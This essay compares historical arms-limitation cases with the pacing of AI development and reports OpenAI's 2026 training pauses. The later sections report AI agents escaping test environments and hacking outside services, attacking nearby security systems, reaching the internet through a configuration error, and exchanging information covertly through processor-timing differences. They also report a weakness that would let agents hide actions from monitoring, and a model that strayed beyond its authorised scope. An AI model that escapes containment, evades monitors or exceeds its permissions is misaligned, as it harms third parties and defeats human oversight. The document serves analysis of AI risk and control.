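The uranium in the last column is closer to weapons grade than it looks from the percentages, because enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. By the International Atomic Energy Agency's yardstick of roughly 42 kilograms per bomb, Iran had enough uranium at 60% for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further, though it would still have had to build the weapons.

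The deal probably reduced the motive to strike. With a year's warning, Israel or the United States could wait, because they would still be able to attack if Iran broke the agreement. The timing of covert attacks fits this. Before the deal, a computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges and assassins killed several nuclear scientists. No comparable attack became public between January 2016, when the limits took effect, and the American withdrawal. After the withdrawal, explosions damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2020 and 2021, and assassins killed the programme's best-known scientist in November 2020.

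However, twenty-eight months is a short test, and the deal also made an attack harder to justify, since a state that bombed Iran while inspectors were certifying its compliance would have had little international support. The deal did not reassure the Israeli government, which campaigned against it. One of Israel's main complaints was that the limits would expire after ten or fifteen years and leave Iran free to build a much larger programme. Krainin's model supports that complaint, since a temporary ceiling followed by a jump can leave a reason to fight from the start. The deal might have led to a longer one, but it ended too soon to tell.

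Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's short breakout time is only part of the explanation, because it had already been down to weeks for several years. An attack had also become much less risky for Israel. In late 2024 Israeli forces badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran relied on to retaliate, and destroyed many of Iran's air defences. Israel and Iran also attacked each other directly for the first time that year, and Fuhrmann and Kreps associate such strikes with this kind of history of open violence.

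American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the uranium enriched to 60% was. In September the Security Council's earlier sanctions came back into force. As in Iraq after 1981, the strikes damaged the programme but left outsiders less able to see what remained of it.

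Both sides stood to gain from the delay the deal created. Iran could sell more oil, and its opponents had time to improve their intelligence and defences. By the time the limits ended, the side with the better air force was in the stronger position.

### The Washington naval treaty

After the First World War, Britain had the world's largest navy, but the United States had announced a plan for one "second to none". Japan was also building quickly. Chadefaux treats the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a bargain over power itself, in which the United States, the rising side, gave up growth to calm its rivals. He argues that the tension between Britain and the United States was real, although it is easy to dismiss now because the two never fought.

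The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers to a ratio of 5 for Britain, 5 for the United States and 3 for Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. It stopped most construction of these ships for ten years. The United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. To reassure Japan, Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific.

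The Washington treaty's limits on capital ships held for more than a decade, but the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. It restricted each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and the navies began competing to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Washington treaty also allowed some unfinished capital ships to become aircraft carriers. Japan converted two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The cap on the most important weapon of 1922 thus moved some effort into one that turned out to matter more. A limit on AI computing could likewise move effort into better methods.

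Japan benefited more from the ratio than many of its officers believed. American industry was far larger, so without a treaty the United States could have built a much greater lead. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the treaty partly because he knew Japan couldn't afford a naval race. But other officers had wanted 70%, not 60%, and saw the lower figure as dangerous and humiliating. Their influence grew after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States, did not get it, and in December 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits ended two years later.

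The end of the cap allowed a large shift in power. In 1940 the US Congress approved an enormous expansion of the fleet, and Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. If each side's chance of winning matched its share of combined strength, Japan's would have fallen from 41% to 23% in three years. In Levy's account, Japan worried most about its shortage of resources and America's greater economic power, even though the naval decline looks like a strong preventive motive. The American oil embargo of 1941 made the shortage urgent. A naval cap would not have solved the shortage or closed the economic gap.

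The treaty may have succeeded at first simply because none of the governments wanted to pay for the ships. The US Congress was already reluctant to fund them, and the navy took up about a third of Japan's budget. The treaty may only have formalised a slowdown that would have happened anyway. Even so, each government could disarm more safely because the others had promised to do the same, and none had to guess whether its rivals would resume building first. The treaty made restraint easier while its members wanted it, but it couldn't stop a member from building more ships once its aims had changed.

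Chadefaux also describes a gentler kind of limit. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which let German industry grow but made it difficult to turn that growth into a secret military build-up. The authority could not have stopped a determined government by force, but it could have given early warning, which is closer to making growth visible than to slowing it. American protection and the shared fear of the Soviet Union may explain much of the peace that followed.

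### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A state has territory that its neighbours can locate, its army has to cross ground or water to reach them, and it usually survives defeat in some form. AI systems run on hardware that humans own and mostly control, so a conflict might begin with the whole of one side inside the other's territory. This would give humans a great advantage at first. But a system could end that advantage very quickly by copying itself to enough other computers, and nothing in the history of states resembles this.

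States also have long records, so governments can study how a rival behaved when it was weaker, what it did with earlier gains, and whether it kept its treaties. Past conflict is one of the best predictors in the statistical studies, but humans and AI systems have no such history. A system's behaviour in tests is a poor substitute if the system can recognise them, and its successor may behave differently.

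The weapons in these cases were unusually easy to count. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, and inspectors could weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. Kocher argues on Political Violence at a Glance that the United States could probably deter China from building a navy able to project power worldwide, because the investment would be visible and take decades to pay off. Computer chips are also visible in some of these ways, but the abilities of the models trained on them are not. Levy warns that even for states, the standard indices of power miss many sudden gains, such as a new railway or a large arms purchase.

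Finally, the cases involve thresholds that both sides understood, such as a first nuclear bomb, which made a state much less likely to be attacked. Nobody knows which AI capability would have a comparable effect, or whether reaching it would deter humans or frighten them into acting. The 1922 treaty could fix a ratio because the navies already agreed on what a battleship was worth, and Japan's rivals had two years' notice when it decided to leave. Humans would have to set an AI limit before they had agreed on what AI capabilities were worth.

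## How evenly AI has grown, and the slowdowns tried so far

AI capabilities have on average grown at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, but some have jumped within months. Developers have also begun to slow down on purpose. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of its newest models, for two weeks and then for 11 days, after AI systems escaped the environments meant to contain them. The pauses were too short to visibly affect the pace of progress. OpenAI gave safety and security as its reasons, not fear that a fast rise in AI power would lead to conflict.

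### A steady average with one jump

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in roughly a straight line, by about 14 points a year. Between the start of 2025 and June 2026, no new record-holder beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, or about 12 weeks of progress at that rate.

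The one clear jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score rose from 130 to 136.6 in a day. Epoch fits separate trend lines to the models before and after this change, and the second line starts about 4.7 points above where the first had reached by that date. The older models had improved by about 6 points a year, so the new method brought about nine months of progress at once. It also more than doubled the rate of improvement from then on.

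The exact figures depend on how Epoch AI divides the data. An earlier Epoch analysis dated the change to April 2024 and found that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, including the index itself. The exception was a programming test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, though it has little data from before the reasoning models. The other three consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which are easier to train models on because computers can check the answers automatically. Abilities that are harder to check, perhaps including some that would matter in a conflict, may have grown at a different pace.

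### Abilities that moved faster than the average

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts an AI system into an unfamiliar game without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Human testers solve essentially all the games. ARC Prize reports that the best AI score was about 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

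Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test in a different setup, which let it retain its internal reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model itself did not change between the two runs. Better software around a model can therefore produce a sudden gain without further training, and a limit on training would not prevent it.

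METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This measure has no upper limit in principle. Epoch fits a line to the logarithm of this length, so a straight-line trend means that the length doubles at regular intervals. In May 2026, METR warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest model it had tested was already at that limit. METR's tests might not detect a jump now in the length of tasks that models can complete.

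Of the AI abilities for which there is recent evidence, cyberattack is the most directly relevant to conflict. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026, and by September it had placed Astra in the next category, "Critical". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes that Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The move between categories took seven months, though a model can cross a threshold without a jump in ability.

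Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Google's browser engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI was testing its own model and has an interest in impressive results, but it also had to restrict the model because of them.

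How large the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra looks depends on the measure.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 162 | 166 |
| Score on computer tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Time per computer task | about 75 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| Forbidden cyber requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model tried to attack nearby security systems | 56% | 0% |

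The index scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the other figures come from OpenAI. In the last test, OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks, and left the surrounding security systems as tempting targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published two days later, reports a rate of 48% for Sol on a similar test. If the result holds outside tests, Astra is better able to attack than its predecessor but less likely to do so.

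### From ability to the chance of winning

None of these scores is a chance of winning a fight, since the tests consist of fixed tasks with no opponent. Even a perfect measure of ability would not settle whether power was growing smoothly. For its mathematics index, Epoch uses a standard statistical formula in which a model answers a question correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve is S-shaped, so as ability rises steadily, the chance of success hardly changes at first, then climbs quickly, then levels off. This may partly explain the leap on ARC-AGI-3, because many of its games could have become solvable at about the same time.

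The chance of winning a conflict might follow a similar curve. In an invented example, θ is the strength of AI systems, b is the strength of human defences, and a(θ − b) grows by 1.5 every year. The AI side's chance of winning could go from 1% to 4%, 17%, 48%, 80% and 95% over five years. Two of the yearly steps are larger than 30 percentage points, which is above Powell's threshold of 25 for patient sides when war destroys a fifth of the benefits, so even steady growth in ability could lead to war.

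At half that speed, the largest yearly step is about 18 points, and Powell's condition is never met. The full rise from 1% to 95% would still be large enough to meet Krainin's condition for long-term shifts. Nobody knows whether a real conflict would follow this curve, or where on it today's systems are. If one does, a developer who can slow growth for only a few years should do so during the steep part, and smooth growth so far is weak evidence that growth will stay smooth.

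### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

If AI systems made AI research steadily faster, each generation of systems should arrive sooner or improve by more than the last, and test scores plotted over time should bend upwards. Epoch looked for this bend by comparing eight types of curve, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this.

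On the three measures that had sped up, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. That suggests a single change of method more than a continuous acceleration. Epoch associates the change with developers, at around the same time, using more computing power on each answer, relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), and having models write out their reasoning. However, several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not rule them out.

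Astra, which provides a later check, scored 166. Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. If a strong feedback loop had already begun, Astra would probably have scored further above the trend.

This evidence doesn't rule out a weaker loop. The index has no natural unit, so growth that looks linear on it may be exponential on another scale, as it is when measured by METR's task lengths. AI help may also be making up for research problems that are getting harder, in which case progress would have slowed without that help.

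OpenAI's reports suggest that AI systems are doing more of the research. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published two posts about the pace of its work and the dangers of building more powerful models ever faster. That month, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help.

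An intern that needs this much supervision probably doesn't yet produce the runaway growth that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The share of research done by AI is also a different measure from Epoch's index, because that share can grow before the pace of progress visibly changes. If people remain the bottleneck, progress could speed up suddenly once they no longer are. A developer who waited for the index to rise faster before slowing down might therefore act too late.

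### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

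A second reason to slow down appeared on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's published safety rules required it to slow development until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI always intended to release Astra, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

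The main interruptions of that summer and autumn differed in scope.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Stated reason | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | The July attack and early signs of Astra's cyber ability | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same, and a need for more evidence that the models behaved as intended | New safety and security requirements in place |
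| Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | Software fixes and a ban on internet access during training |
| The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandoned in September | Concerns about the model's safety | – |

None of these stopped all AI work at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the August pause. But OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the pause came at great cost and delayed its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. That extra computing is still needed after training resumes, so it could slow progress slightly for much longer than two weeks.

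The monitoring also gives OpenAI a much faster way to stop suspicious activity. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is far quicker than negotiating a pause with rival companies, though an hour may still be too long if a system needs only minutes to copy itself elsewhere.

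The September pause led to a more lasting restriction, with OpenAI resuming training without live internet access. A research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI used the following 11 days to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. In one experiment, described in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents in separate environments with no network connection between them exchanged information through tiny differences in processor timing.

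OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and moved training to an offline environment with stored copies of web pages, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This limits what the models can reach but not how capable they can become. It is closer to a cap on AI power than the pause was, and it will last as long as OpenAI keeps to it and the barriers hold.

Outsiders could not fully confirm that the repairs worked. During a trial review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and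 Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself had decided when to stop training and when its defences were good enough to resume.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's documents describe the risks that attackers could misuse the models and that the models could take harmful, unauthorised actions. They don't discuss humans becoming the weaker side or AI systems expecting an attack. The pauses are evidence that a company will stop work to secure its systems, but not that anyone has slowed AI to reduce motives for preventive conflict.

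Part of OpenAI's reasoning does resemble the argument for slower growth. The company wrote in August that its models' abilities were "rapidly accelerating" and that its ability to understand and control them had to stay ahead. This is close to Salib and Goldstein's concern about the balance between AI and human capabilities, but it includes no estimate of how fast is too fast.

While OpenAI had stopped improving its models, it also improved its control over them and announced some of this publicly. Such a pause could give a system whose goals conflict with its developer's a reason to act before the new controls arrive. None of the documents describes a model trying to do this, but that is weak evidence because the first controls came within days and present systems may not plan this way. A longer pause with stronger systems would be a harder test.

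### Too short to change the pace

At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, a complete halt would reduce growth on the index by about half a point if it lasted two weeks and about 0.4 points if it lasted 11 days. The 90% range for a single recent model's score is nearly 6 points wide, so nobody could detect pauses this short in the scores. A new record-holder would have to arrive about 12 weeks late to fall below the range that Epoch's trend predicts.

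Returning to the slower growth of the period before reasoning models would take far more. If all the leading developers paused together and advanced at 14 points a year the rest of the time, they would have to pause for about 30 weeks of every year to bring the average down to 6 points. Training more slowly all year would have the same average effect and avoid repeated stops and starts, which might create jumps.

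Six of OpenAI's rivals (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind) continued to release models between 24 July and 13 August, according to Epoch's list. None of these models beat the existing record. The releases show that OpenAI could not expect its rivals to wait, but not whether any of them slowed its research after July, because they had presumably done most of the training earlier.

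OpenAI's lead was small. Astra scored two points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, about seven weeks of progress at the current rate, and Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software engineering. The two models tied on another combined index, from Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI could pause for a few weeks and still be level or slightly ahead. A pause of several months might have put it clearly behind, which is the difficulty described in the race models.

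### Whether the next release was a larger step

Epoch's index shows little sign that OpenAI released a backlog of capability at once after the August pause. OpenAI's best score rose from 161.7 in April, for GPT-5.5 Pro, to 166 in early September, for Astra. This was a gain of a little over 4 points in 19 weeks, compared with about 5 on the general trend. Measured from GPT-5.6 Sol in July, however, the gain was 4 points in eight weeks, about twice the trend, because Sol had not improved on OpenAI's earlier record.

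The August delay was probably too short to build up much unreleased capability. OpenAI had also held back some training runs instead of finishing them and withholding the results, so there was less to release when work resumed.

OpenAI released Astra's most dangerous abilities more slowly than the rest. It gave the general version to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It limited the advanced cybersecurity abilities, which are the most useful in an attack, to a small group of testers at first and planned to expand access gradually to people defending computer systems. This restriction works only if the model keeps refusing forbidden requests, and in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of them.

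GPT-6.1 Astra is a more worrying case for smoothness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI had to abandon the planned release because of safety concerns. In internal tests, the model reportedly did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Unlike a postponed training run, this model already exists. If OpenAI uses what it learned to build a successor and releases that instead, the public will get two generations of improvement at once. OpenAI could reduce the jump by releasing weaker versions first or widening access slowly, as it did with Astra's cyber abilities.

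### Calls for a common pace

By the autumn, some industry leaders were calling for a slowdown that no company could carry out alone. In an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

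The two companies' promise gives evaluators access but doesn't limit the rate or level of AI growth, though it could help with a later limit. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI that the company then had to fix, so outsiders can evidently learn things that a company has missed or not disclosed. If evaluators at several companies could also confirm that a training run had stopped, each company would have less reason to suspect that its own pause was letting a rival take the lead. To do this, evaluators would need continuous access and the right to report their findings before the company decided to resume training.
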